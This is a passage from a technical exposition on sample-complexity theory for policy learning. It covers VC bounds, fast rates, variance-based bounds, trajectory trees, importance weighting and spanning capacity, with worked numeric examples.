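No learning method can guarantee a better rate than √(d/n) on every task. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, proved that for any class with VC dimension d and any method of choosing from it, some task distribution makes the expected estimation error at least about 0.17·√(d/n) when n is large compared with d. Earlier results implied a constant of only 0.0009.

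In the hard task, suppose an agent meets ten situations equally often and must answer yes or no in each. The class contains all 1,024 ways of doing so, so d = 10. In each situation, the better answer is right with probability (1 + β)/2 and the other with probability (1 − β)/2, where β is small. With 10,000 samples, each situation comes up about 1,000 times, and the learner picks the answer that was right more often.

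The sample almost always favours the better answer when β is large. It often favours the worse one when β is tiny, but the wrong choice then loses almost nothing. The expected loss is greatest in between, at β ≈ 0.75/√(n/d), which here is 0.024. At that value, the better answer is right 51.2% of the time, and the sample favours the worse one with probability 23%. Each such mistake loses 2.4 points, so the average loss is 0.54 points.

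Twice the standard bound on the gap guarantees an estimation error of at most 54 points, a hundred times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guarantee has to hold for every class with d = 10 and for 95% of samples, while 0.54 is an average for one small class. Both numbers depend on n in nearly the same way.

### One fixed task

In the lower bound, the hardest β depends on n. With 100 times as much data, the hardest task has a β one tenth as large. But a developer who collects more data is usually still working on the same task, so the next table keeps β at 0.024 and lets n grow. All figures are limits on the estimation error, or approximate values of it, in percentage points.

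| Samples (n) | Guarantee from the VC bound | Hardest task for that n | Fixed task, β = 0.024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 147 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 0.17 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6 | 0.054 | below 10⁻¹¹ |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the guarantee falls by a factor of 2.8, while the error on the fixed task falls by a factor of about 26. Beyond 100,000 samples, the error becomes negligible because the probability that the sample favours the wrong answer falls exponentially in n.

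Each value of β has its own learning curve, nearly flat at first and then dropping steeply. The worst-case rate is the upper envelope of all these curves, and it touches each of them at only one sample size. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) criticise the classical theory for bounding only this envelope, since in practice the data source stays the same and the learner chooses how much to collect. They show that when the distribution is fixed and the class contains a perfect or near-perfect rule, the error of the best learning method decays exponentially, like 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly, depending only on the class.

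Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extended this to tasks on which no rule in the class is perfect. For a finite class, such as the 1,024 policies above, the estimation error decays exponentially. An infinite class has one of three rates: nearly exponential, faster than 1/√n (though possibly only slightly), or arbitrarily slow. Only classes with infinite VC dimension can have the third rate, and not all of them do. So for any class with finite d, there is a method whose estimation error on every fixed task eventually falls faster than 1/√n.

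A class is nearly exponential unless its policies can fit any answers to an endless series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The delivery robot's threshold policies can do this if battery charge is a real number. The first question is whether the robot recharges at 50%, the second is about 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and each later question is about the midpoint of the range that remains. Some threshold fits the answers however long this continues, so the guarantee is only that the decay is faster than 1/√n. If the gauge shows whole percentages, the robot has only about a hundred distinct policies and the decay is exponential.

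A developer cannot tell from these results when the fast decay begins, because the constants depend on the unknown task distribution. If β is small enough, the flat part of the curve can extend beyond any given number of samples. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) still defends the approach, arguing that real data are rarely worst-case, and applies it to the ordinary method of choosing whatever scores best in training.

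### When some policy is nearly perfect

Faster decay can also come with an explicit guarantee, if the class contains a policy that never fails. Training can then discard every policy with even one failure. A policy with true risk above ε survives n samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that any of N policies does so is at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

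ε = ln(N/δ)/n,

with no square root. For 1,000 policies and 10,000 samples, the surviving policy's true risk is at most 0.1 points. The general formula allowed an estimation error of 4.6 points for the same numbers.

When some policy never fails, a single failure is enough to rule out a bad one, and a policy that fails 1% of the time will typically fail within a few hundred samples. Telling a policy that succeeds 51% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes tens of thousands of samples, because both fail about half the time.

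For infinite classes the corresponding order is d·ln(n/d)/n. The logarithm is harder to remove here, and the usual analysis of picking the rule with the best training score doesn't remove it. Other methods reach d/n, including one that takes a majority vote among three rules, each of which fits its training data perfectly.

Most classes contain no perfect policy, and Mathiasen and colleagues settled in August 2026 what happens in between. Let L* be the true risk of the best policy in the class. The best achievable guarantee on the estimation error is, up to constants,

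√( L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

When L* = 0, only the 1/n term remains. When L* = 0.001 and d = 10, the 1/n term dominates until n reaches about 10,000, so ten times as much data makes the bound nearly ten times smaller. Beyond that, the square-root term dominates, and ten times as much data makes the bound only about three times smaller. If the best policy fails 20% of the time (L* = 0.2), the square-root term starts to dominate at around n = 50.

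The method that achieves this may return a rule from outside the class. For the ordinary method of choosing the rule with the best training score, the known guarantee multiplies the part containing d by an extra √ln(1/L*) in the first term and ln(n/d) in the second. The theorem is again about rates. Its constant is 200 million, so for d = 10 and δ = 0.05 it is vacuous below about 3.4 billion samples, even when a perfect policy exists.

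*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the answers contain no noise, but possibly no policy in the class gets them all right, the rate of decay depends on the diameter K of the class. K is the largest number of inputs on which two policies in the class disagree. If K is finite, a sample proportional to about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε suffices, up to logarithms and terms in δ. If K is infinite, the required sample grows like 1/ε², as it does with noise.

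The robot's thresholds have infinite diameter when charge is a real number, because two different thresholds disagree on every one of the infinitely many charges between them. If the gauge has ten levels, K is 10, and the robot can memorise the right answer at each level. The hard cases have a huge number of rare inputs whose answers are fixed but look like tosses of a slightly biased coin, so a learner that sees each input at most once can't tell the rule from noise.

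### Clear differences between actions

The margin is how much better the best action is than the alternative in a given situation. A large margin speeds up learning for the same reason that a large β does. According to *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017), the estimation error can fall faster than the uncertainty about any single policy's value, and how much faster depends largely on the margin. A developer can therefore identify the best policy more precisely than they can estimate its value.

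If a problem has no natural margin, a designer can sometimes create one. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) let a policy decline to choose between two actions and receive the average of their rewards plus a small bonus p. When the actions are nearly equal, abstaining gives a higher reward than either, so the policy no longer has to learn which is better, and that is the slow part of learning. Its error relative to the best policy that never abstains is then of order d·ln(n/d)/(p·n). Without the bonus, the error is of order √( d·ln(n/d)/n ). Halving p doubles the first bound, so the faster rate is useful only if abstaining has real value, for instance because a human operator takes over.

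### Less noise needs less data

For 0/1 rewards, a policy with risk L* has reward variance σ² = L*(1 − L*). When L* is small, σ² is close to L*, so the term √(L*·d/n) is nearly σ·√(d/n). Low risk helps because it means low variance, and a bound can use the variance directly.

Hoeffding's inequality ignores it. Bernstein-type inequalities don't, and Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that needs only the variance V of a policy's rewards on the training sample, which a developer can calculate. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all N policies,

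L(π) − L̂(π) ≤ √( 2V·ln(2N/δ)/n ) + 7·ln(2N/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

With 1,000 policies, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, a policy that succeeds half the time has σ = √V = 0.5 and a bound of 2.5 percentage points, slightly worse than the 2.3 from Hoeffding. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time has σ of about 0.1 and a bound of 0.7 points.

If only the first term counted, the required sample size would be proportional to σ², so the noisier policy would need 25 times as much data for the same guarantee. The second term reduces this ratio at modest sample sizes. A guarantee of 1 point takes about 57,800 samples with σ = 0.5 and 6,050 with σ = 0.1, a ratio of 9.6. A guarantee of 0.1 points takes about 5.35 million and 259,000, a ratio of 21.

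Maurer and Pontil also have a version of their bound for infinite classes, with larger constants. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, it gives 8.9 points with σ = 0.5 and 3.1 with σ = 0.1, while the standard VC bound gives 9.5 for both. At n = 10,000, it gives 34 points for the noisier policy, which is worse than the standard bound's 27.

The variance can also help choose a policy. Suppose one policy earns exactly 0.5 in every episode, and another earns 0 or 1 with an average just below 0.5. The second will often have the better training score by luck. Maurer and Pontil propose adding a penalty proportional to √(V/n) to each policy's empirical risk. If one of the best policies has zero variance, the penalty reduces the estimation error to order 1/n. They also give a case where choosing by training score alone cannot do better than order 1/√n.

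Athey and Wager found the same dependence on variance when learning whom to treat from records of past decisions. For large n, their method's expected estimation error is at most a constant times √(S·d/n), where S measures the variance of the estimated benefit of treatment. This avoids the extra factor of √ln n in earlier variance-based bounds. They also prove a worst-case lower bound of 0.33·√(S·d/n) for treatment effects that shrink like 1/√n. When effects are much smaller than that, all policies are about equally good, so a wrong choice loses almost nothing, and when they are much larger, whom to treat soon becomes obvious and the error falls faster than the bound.

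### From the bound to the value of more data

Doubling the data cuts the bound by only 27%, but the policy may improve a lot or not at all. On the fixed task with β = 0.024, the error falls quickly while the bound falls slowly. If all the policies in a class are equally good, like the 1,000 coin-tossers, the bound keeps shrinking but performance never improves.

To show that more data would help little, a developer needs a lower bound on the error for their own task, or measurements of performance at several sample sizes. Worst-case lower bounds of order √(d/n) are not enough, because they show only that for each n some task is that hard, and the developer's task may be much easier.

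The reduction per sample in the first table is a particularly misleading measure of value because it is largest where the bound is least informative. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 samples lowers the guarantee on the estimation error from 147 points to 109. No policy can be more than 100 points worse than another, so this 38-point reduction gives the developer no new information. For d = 10, the guarantee drops below 100 points at around 2,440 samples.

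A small bound limits how much further data can help. If g is the bound on the gap, the chosen policy's risk is within 2g of the best in its class, so more data of the same kind can lower it by at most 2g. With a million samples, this cap is 6.6 percentage points. The risk is also at most L̂ + g and cannot fall below zero, so L̂ + g is a second cap. If the chosen policy succeeds on 98% of the million training samples, more data can lower its risk by at most 5.3 points.

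Both caps hold with the same 95% probability as the bound. They also assume that the task distribution and policy class stay fixed, and the cap of 2g assumes that the search found the best training score. But a developer who needs ten more points and has a cap of 6.6 can conclude that more of the same data will not be enough, and that the improvement must come from a richer class, a better search or a different kind of data.

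With 1,000 samples the cap of 2g is 147 points, so it excludes nothing. The next thousand samples might add 40 points or none.

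## How one set of episodes can score every policy in a class

The VC bound assumes that the same n samples can score every policy in the class. In classification they can, because a labelled picture shows whether each classifier was right about it. An episode shows only what followed from the actions the agent took. If the delivery robot sets off with 45% charge and runs out of power halfway, the episode counts against policies that set off at 45%, but it can't score policies that recharge first, because it doesn't show whether the robot would have arrived after recharging.

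In *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*, Peshkin and Mukherjee say the difficulty arises because each policy generates its own distribution of experiences, whereas all classifiers are tested on the same examples.

The simplest way round this is to run every policy on its own episodes. A 5-point guarantee for 1,000 policies took about 2,120 shared samples. If each policy needs 2,120 episodes of its own, the total is 2.1 million. For a million policies, the total is 3.5 billion instead of 3,500. The number of episodes now grows at least in proportion to the number of policies, rather than to its logarithm, so this method can't handle an infinite class.

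### A branch for every action

*Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) gets round the problem with a simulator that can start from any state, try any action, and return a random next state and a reward. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the environment's state.) The simulator may use information that is not available to the policy. In the paper's lift-controller example, the simulator tracks every waiting passenger, but the policy's only input is which call buttons people have pressed.

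Suppose the robot first decides whether to recharge and then whether to take the ramp or the lift. The simulator tries both first actions, then tries both routes from each resulting situation. The result is a trajectory tree with three decision points, six simulated transitions and four possible endings. For H decisions with two actions each, a tree has 2^H − 1 decision points and 2^(H+1) − 2 transitions.

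A policy follows one path through the tree. Starting at the root, it chooses an action based on the observation, moves along that branch, and repeats this until the path ends. Its return on that tree is the total reward along the path. Another policy may take a different path, but the tree contains that path too, so one tree can score every policy in the class. A policy's training score is its average return over m independently built trees.

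For any one policy, the returns on different trees are independent, and their expected value is the policy's true expected reward. Kearns and colleagues show this by imagining that the simulator produces the policy's own path first and fills in the other branches afterwards, which leaves the distribution of trees unchanged. So Hoeffding's inequality applies to each policy, and the union bound extends it to a finite class as before, with m trees in place of n samples. The resulting formula doesn't contain H, so for 1,000 policies, 2,120 trees guarantee estimates within 5 points whether an episode has 2 decisions or 200.

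But each tree needs more transitions as H grows. With ten decisions it takes 2,046, so 2,120 trees take 4.3 million. Testing the 1,000 policies separately would take 21 million, about five times as many. The two methods need the same number of transitions when the class has about 205 policies. With 20 decisions, this happens at about 105,000 policies, and for smaller classes it takes fewer transitions to test each policy separately.

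### Counting patterns on trees

An infinite class needs a count of distinct patterns again. With two actions, a deterministic policy is a yes-or-no function of what the agent has observed so far, so the class has an ordinary VC dimension d. If two policies earn different returns on some tree, they must have chosen different actions at some decision point in it, since otherwise they would have followed the same path. The number of return patterns on m trees is therefore no larger than the number of action patterns on all the decision points in those trees. There are fewer than m·2^H such points, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of patterns to

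(em·2^H/d)^d.

The logarithm of this is d·ln(em/d) + d·H·ln 2, so the exponential number of decision points contributes only a term proportional to H. If each episode ends in success or failure, the ghost-sample proof works with trees as the samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy in the class,

|L(π) − L̂(π)| ≤ √( (8/m)·( d·ln(2em/d) + d·H·ln 2 + ln(4/δ) ) ).

For partial rewards, Kearns and colleagues compare each return with a threshold, which gives a class of yes-or-no functions on trees with a dimension of order H·d. By their theorem, on the order of (H·d + ln(1/δ))/ε² trees are enough to keep every gap below ε. (The inequality in their proof would add a factor of about ln(1/ε), but chaining can remove it.) The theorem includes neither the number of states nor any measure of the environment's complexity.

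The next table shows the bound for success-or-failure returns with d = 5, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. It uses the exact number of decision points per tree, 2^H − 1.

| Decisions per episode (H) | Bound on the gap (points) | Simulated transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 26 | 20 million |
| 20 | 31 | 21 billion |
| 30 | 35 | 21 trillion |

Going from one decision to 30 makes the guarantee less than twice as wide but requires a billion times as much simulation. Measuring the data by the number of trees hides nearly all of this increase.

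Kearns and colleagues suggest building the trees lazily, simulating a branch only when a policy reaches it. Scoring one deterministic policy then takes at most H transitions per tree. Scoring 1,000 policies on 10,000 trees, each 20 decisions deep, takes at most 200 million transitions, compared with 21 billion for building the whole trees. In the worst case, lazy building needs as many transitions as running each policy on fresh episodes, but policies that begin in the same way share their first branches. Policies also get the same random outcomes wherever their paths coincide, which makes their scores easier to compare.

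However, a search of this kind may miss the best policy in the class. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) gives algorithms whose data requirement grows only polynomially with H, but with a more restricted guarantee. Some restriction is unavoidable because, for some classes with small d, every method needs exponentially many samples.

### Policies that act at random

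A policy that recharges with probability 70% can follow more than one path through the tree. Averaging its return over all these paths, weighted by their probabilities, may require the complete tree. Kearns and colleagues instead turn it into a deterministic policy with one more input. At each decision point, the simulator draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and stores it in the tree. The policy recharges if r is at most 0.7 and sets off otherwise. It still has a 70% chance of recharging, but its path is fixed once the tree exists.

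The bound then holds with the VC dimension of the modified policies, which equals the pseudo-dimension of the original action probabilities. For example, after the change, all policies that ignore their observations and recharge with some fixed probability q become threshold rules that compare r with q, so this class has d = 1.

### Fixing the simulator's random numbers

Ng and Jordan do the same for the randomness in the environment. A computer simulation normally gets its randomness by calling a random number generator, so the developer can draw the numbers in advance and hand them to the simulator. In PEGASUS, a scenario consists of a starting situation and a list of random numbers, such as one for each step. Once these are fixed, any sequence of actions has only one possible outcome. (The random numbers with which an LLM samples its tokens can be fixed in the same way.)

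A scenario is in effect a compact trajectory tree. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps, the developer stores 100,000 random numbers instead of 20 million transitions, and the simulator computes any path when needed. All branches at the same depth share a random number, whereas in a trajectory tree they are independent. This doesn't affect the guarantee for two actions, because each policy still follows only one path per scenario, and different scenarios are independent. The number of scenarios needed grows only polynomially with the horizon. As Kearns and colleagues note, this is the number of lists of random numbers, not of calls to the simulator, so finding the best policy can still take a lot of computation.

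Fixing the random numbers also makes the training score a deterministic function of the policy's parameters, so standard optimisation methods can maximise it. Ng and Jordan used a form of gradient ascent to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal one kilometre away. The policies had 30 adjustable weights, and each episode had up to 500 steps, but training used only 30 scenarios. They repeated the training ten times and tested each policy on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km, while an earlier method had produced rides of about 7 km.

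The theory would not have predicted success with so little data. At n = 30, the standard VC bound is vacuous even for d = 1, and Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of 25 points for a single policy chosen in advance. The designers helped by picking the 15 features of the bicycle's state that the policy used and by adding rewards for progress towards the goal. Still, the true gap must have been far smaller than the bound could guarantee.

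With infinitely many actions, the guarantee can fail even for a very simple class. In Ng and Jordan's counterexample, each policy always takes one fixed action, and every action wins with probability one half. The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each scenario, and an action loses if the number falls in that action's losing set. Each losing set is made up of intervals with a total length of one half, and there are so many sets that, for any finite list of random numbers, at least one set contains none of them. The action with that losing set wins in every training scenario, so its training score is 100%, although its true success rate is 50%.

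The problem disappears if the simulator uses the same losing numbers for every action. For infinite action sets, the guarantee therefore depends on the combined complexity of the policies and the simulator, and Ng and Jordan prove one for cases where this complexity is limited and the dynamics are smooth. In a small grid world with four actions and 65,536 policies, they also found that scrambling the random numbers differently for each state and action made the chosen policies slightly worse.

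Outside a computer, nobody can rerun an episode with the same luck and different actions. Inventory management comes close, because a shop's orders usually don't affect what its customers want to buy. The shop can therefore use a record of past demand as the fixed random numbers and calculate what any ordering policy would have cost. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (Xie, Ma and Xin, 2026) analyses this case for n recorded demand sequences of T periods each, with costs averaged over the periods. Demand can be correlated over time in any way, but the records must include demand that the shop couldn't meet, which sales figures alone don't show.

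If the shop tops up its stock to a fixed level S in every period, the expected gap is of order √(1/n), however large T is. The same holds if it uses a different level in each period, even though this class has T adjustable numbers. Another common rule is to wait until the stock falls below s and then order up to S. This rule has only two adjustable numbers, but Xie and colleagues show that its gap can grow with T, though no faster than √(log T/n). A tiny change in s can bring one order forward and shift the timing of all later orders, so longer records give these policies more ways to differ.

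### Reweighting recorded episodes

Without a simulator, the developer may have only n recorded episodes, collected by some policy b that chose its actions with known probabilities. Importance weighting uses them to estimate the value of a different policy π. It multiplies the return of each episode by the importance weight

w = [π(a₁)/b(a₁)] · [π(a₂)/b(a₂)] · … · [π(a_H)/b(a_H)],

where π(a_t) and b(a_t) are the probabilities with which the two policies would choose the recorded action at step t, given what the agent had observed by then. An episode that π would produce twice as often as b gets a weight of 2.

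The probability of an episode depends on the environment's responses as well as on the agent's actions. But the environment responds to the same actions in the same way under both policies, so its part cancels in the ratio, and Peshkin and Mukherjee can calculate w without a model of the environment. The average of w times the return is also an unbiased estimate. If b produces episode e with probability b(e) and return R(e), then

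Σ b(e)·[π(e)/b(e)]·R(e) = Σ π(e)·R(e),

which is the true value of π, provided that b sometimes produces every episode that π can produce.

The weighted returns can have high variance. Suppose b chooses uniformly among A actions at each of H steps, and π is deterministic. An episode matches π at every step with probability 1/A^H, in which case its weight is A^H. Otherwise its weight is zero. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is A^(2H)/A^H = A^H. If π succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single weighted return is p·A^H − p², or A^H − 1 for a policy that always succeeds.

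With A = 2 and H = 20, A^H is 1,048,576. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the variance of the estimate from a single random episode is about 524,000, compared with 0.25 for an episode that the policy runs itself. Estimating its success rate with a standard error of 5 points takes 100 of its own episodes or about 210 million random ones. With 10,000 random episodes, there is a 99% chance that none matches the policy, which makes the estimate zero. If one episode matches and succeeds, the estimated success rate is about 10,500%. The estimate is correct on average because these rare overestimates offset the zeros.

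Kearns and colleagues also analyse episodes with random actions, but they average only the returns of episodes whose actions match the policy's. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but it still requires enough matches. For N deterministic policies and two actions, their guarantee requires 2^(H+3)·ln(2N/δ)/ε² episodes. With 1,000 policies, H = 20 decisions and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 36 billion episodes. Their bound for infinite classes grows faster, like 4^H, although a proof that used the variance could reduce this to about 2^H.

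Importance weighting works much better when b and the policy being evaluated act alike. Suppose b chooses the same action as a deterministic policy π with probability 95% at each of 20 steps. The average squared weight is then 1/0.95^20, or about 2.8, so evaluating π with episodes from b takes a few times as many episodes as running π itself for the same precision. But if there are only two actions and a policy always takes the one b chooses with probability 5%, the average squared weight is 20^20, or about 10^26. Data from b are good for judging small changes to b but nearly useless for judging very different policies. Peshkin and Mukherjee recommend collecting data with uniformly random actions when the developer knows nothing about the returns or the policies to be evaluated.

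Randomness in the evaluated policies also helps. If each policy chooses between two actions and gives both a probability of at least 10%, the largest possible weight after 20 uniformly random steps is 1.8^20, about 127,000, instead of a million. Data from another policy are sometimes better than a policy's own. If π succeeds in only one of 1,000 episodes, most of its episodes are failures that add little information, and data from a policy that succeeds more often can give a more precise estimate of π's performance.

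### Learning from records of single decisions

With one decision per episode, each weight is a single ratio instead of a product of ratios, so it can stay small. In a medical trial that assigns a drug by coin toss, each patient whose treatment agrees with the policy gets a weight of 2, and the others get zero. Learning from ordinary medical records is harder, because doctors decided whom to treat and nobody wrote down the probabilities. Athey and Wager show how to choose a treatment policy from such observational data.

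Their method fits three models to the records. For a patient with characteristics x, e(x) is the estimated probability that the doctors would treat the patient, and μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. The estimated benefit of treating this patient starts from μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). A correction then accounts for the actual outcome y:

- for a treated patient, add (y − μ₁(x))/e(x);
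- for an untreated patient, subtract (y − μ₀(x))/(1 − e(x)).

Suppose doctors treat 80% of patients of a certain kind, and the models predict a recovery rate of 70% with the drug and 50% without it. A treated patient who recovers gets a score of 0.2 + 0.3/0.8 = 0.575. An untreated patient who recovers gets 0.2 − 0.5/0.2 = −2.3. The correction to the predicted effect of 0.2 is larger for the untreated patient, partly because untreated patients of this kind are rarer in the data, so each one gets more weight.

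Each patient's number is the same whichever policy we evaluate. To compute a policy's training score, we add the number for each patient the policy would treat, subtract it for each patient it wouldn't, and average over all patients. We can therefore use the same records to score every policy in the class, and choosing the best policy becomes a classification problem in which some examples count more than others.

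Simple importance weights would need accurate treatment probabilities. According to Athey and Wager, an earlier method by Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov used such weights, and its bound shrank at the rate √(d/n) when the probabilities were known, but generally more slowly than 1/√n when they had to be estimated. The scores above are "doubly robust", meaning that they are right on average if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. Each error can therefore shrink as slowly as about n^(−1/4), and the bound will still shrink at the rate 1/√n. Athey and Wager also calculate each patient's score with models fitted to other patients, so that no model is fitted to the outcome it helps to correct.

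With these scores, the estimation error is again of order √(d/n), but under more conditions than in classification. The rate holds only once n exceeds a threshold that depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The search must also find the exact policy with the best training score, which can be difficult.

The records must contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and the records don't include how strong patients looked, the drug will seem better than it is. Athey and Wager can handle some such cases with an instrument, something that affected who got the treatment but had no other effect on the outcome. In a trial where some patients ignore their assignment, the random assignment can be the instrument.

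The other main condition is overlap, which means that for some η above zero, every kind of patient must have had a probability of treatment between η and 1 − η. With η = 0.1, the corrections multiply prediction errors by at most 10. With the same overlap at each of 20 successive decisions, importance weights could be as large as 10^20.

If doctors gave the drug to every patient over 80, overlap fails for that group. The records contain no evidence of how those patients would have done without the drug, and more records from the same doctors would not add any.

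## Why a small VC dimension may not suffice over long horizons

Suppose an agent chooses left or right H times in a row, and only one of the 2^H possible sequences earns a reward. The environment is a binary tree of depth H with the reward at one leaf, and the policy class contains one policy for each fixed sequence of actions. The policies depend only on the step number and can fit any pattern of lefts and rights over the H steps, so the VC dimension d is H. The logarithm of the number of policies is also small, at H·ln 2. Gene Li's blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* gives this as the canonical example of a class that is hard to learn despite its small size.

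When an episode ends at an empty leaf, the agent can rule out one policy but learns nothing about which of the other leaves holds the prize, so it can only try them one by one.

| | H = 10 | H = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VC dimension | 10 | 30 |
| Samples for a 5-point guarantee, if each could score every policy | 2,124 | 4,897 |
| Leaves | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |
| Average number of episodes to find the prize | 513 | 537 million |

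At one episode per second, the average search takes less than nine minutes with 10 decisions and 17 years with 30.

This is consistent with the guarantee for trajectory trees. The environment is deterministic, so a single tree is enough to evaluate every policy exactly, but with 30 decisions that tree has 2.1 billion transitions. The search is long because all failures look alike. If each failed episode revealed the first wrong decision, the agent could correct it in the next episode and would succeed by episode H + 1 at the latest.

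### Policies that become complex when repeated

In this example, training scores are exact given the full tree. Bartlett and Tewari (2006) proved in *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* that, with infinitely many actions, scores can be misleading even when a simulator is available and the policy class has dimension 1.

In the first example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, the reward at each step is the state itself, and an action can move the agent to any other state. Each policy has a finite list of favoured positive states. From a favoured state it moves the agent to exactly 0, and from any other positive state to a point just below 0. From 0 the agent stays at 0, and from any negative state it moves to −1 and stays there.

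After one step all the policies earn nearly the same reward, so the class looks simple. From the second step on, a policy earns 0 if the starting state was on its list and −1 if it wasn't. Since the list can be any finite set, one policy lists exactly the training starts and gets a perfect score on them. If the starts come from a large enough set, this policy fails on nearly all new ones, although another policy in the class lists the whole set and never fails. Bartlett and Tewari show that for any way of choosing a policy from simulated rewards, there is a distribution of starts for which the expected loss is nearly all the reward at stake from the second step on.

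This class has a finite fat-shattering dimension, a variant of the pseudo-dimension that counts only differences above a chosen size. A second, more contrived class has pseudo-dimension 1. Its policies use the first action to store a code number for their list in the binary digits of the state, and the second action to decode it. Here the simulator only moves the agent where the policy sends it, and the complexity comes from applying the policy twice rather than from a complicated simulator, as in Ng and Jordan's counterexample.

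Both classes need unlimited computation, because longer lists take more work to store or decode. Bartlett and Tewari restore uniform convergence by limiting computation. They assume that a policy has p adjustable numbers, and that computing an action, a next state or a reward takes at most τ arithmetic operations and comparisons. Simulating H steps and adding up the rewards then takes at most 6τH operations. An earlier theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum bounds the dimension of any class that can be computed in a limited number of operations. Here it gives a pseudo-dimension of at most 4p(6τH + 3). The required number of simulated episodes is proportional to p, τ and H, up to a logarithm, and doesn't depend on how many numbers describe the state.

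The limit is finite but can be very large. For Ng and Jordan's bicycle task, with a 30-weight policy and 500 steps, it would be about 36 million if each computation took 100 operations, although 30 scenarios were enough for training.

### Spanning capacity

With finitely many actions, a finite VC dimension is enough to make scores on trajectory trees reliable, but it doesn't determine how many samples it takes to build the trees. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures this by the spanning capacity, C(Π), of a policy class Π. A state-action pair is a situation together with an action taken in it. C(Π) is the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at a single step of a deterministic environment, over all choices of step and environment.

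In a one-step problem with A actions, a deterministic environment has a single starting state, so the capacity is at most A. In the hidden-leaf tree, each of the 2^H policies reaches a different leaf, so the capacity is 2^H.

Jia and colleagues also consider "singleton" policies, which take action 1 in one particular state at one particular step and action 0 everywhere else. If there are K possible states at each step, the class has K·H policies. In a deterministic environment, these policies all follow the same path until one reaches its special state. A policy can leave that path at only H points, and it takes action 0 from then on, so the capacity is H + 1 however large K is.

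Singletons and the delivery robot's threshold policies both have d = 1, but Li's thesis shows that the capacity of thresholds can be 2^H. Suppose the environment chooses the battery readings by the same binary search as before, each at the midpoint of the range that could still contain the threshold. After H readings, the thresholds have split into 2^H groups, each with a different path, and the prize can be at the end of any of these paths. With 30 decisions, the capacity is 31 for singletons and 1.07 billion for thresholds.

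If the simulator builds only the branches that some policy in the class can reach, Jia and colleagues show that a trajectory tree takes at most H·C(Π) transitions. About log(|Π|/δ)/ε² trees are enough to find a policy within ε of the best in the class, where |Π| is the number of policies, and the total number of transitions is of order

H·C(Π)·log(|Π|/δ)/ε².

For infinite classes, Li replaces log |Π| with the Natarajan dimension, up to further logarithmic factors. The dimension thus determines how many trees the method needs, and the capacity limits the size of each tree.

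For singletons with K = 1,000 and H = 30, about 2,800 trees guarantee estimates within 5 points. Each tree has at most 2 + 3 + … + 31 = 495 transitions, so the total is at most 1.4 million. For the 2^30 fixed action sequences in a random environment, the same guarantee requires 4,897 trees, less than twice as many. But each of these trees has 2.1 billion transitions, for a total of about 10 trillion.

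In the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows with capacity. In the environment where the class reaches C(Π) different pairs, one pair might have a slightly higher reward than the others, and finding it takes at least on the order of C(Π)·log(1/δ)/ε² samples.

A large capacity shows only that some environment is hard. A real battery doesn't behave like a binary search, so threshold policies may be easy to learn for an actual robot. Linear rules also have exponential capacity, even with two measurements, so one of the simplest classes in use can't have a guarantee that holds in every environment.

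### Learning only by interaction

Without a simulator, every episode begins at the start of the task, and the agent can't jump directly to an earlier state to try another action. If transitions are deterministic, this makes little difference, since the agent can return to any state it has visited by repeating its earlier actions. The bounds in terms of C(Π) still hold.

Limited capacity is no longer enough if transitions are random. Jia and colleagues prove this with an environment of 2^(2H) combination locks, each of which takes a sequence of H correct actions to open. In a small fraction of the locks, following the best policy gives a 75% chance of reward, and a single mistake lowers this to 50%. In all the others, the chance is 50% whatever the agent does. The agent's observations don't reveal which kind of lock it is in or whether it has made a mistake. With a simulator, the agent could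 return to the same lock repeatedly, but through interaction alone it will almost never see a lock twice, because there are about 10^18 of them when H = 30.

For some policy classes, the number of episodes required grows faster than any polynomial in the capacity, the horizon H and 1/ε, where ε is the target accuracy. In one example, the capacity is about 2^(√H·log H), up to a constant in the exponent, and learning to accuracy ε = 2^(−√H) takes a number of episodes exponential in H.

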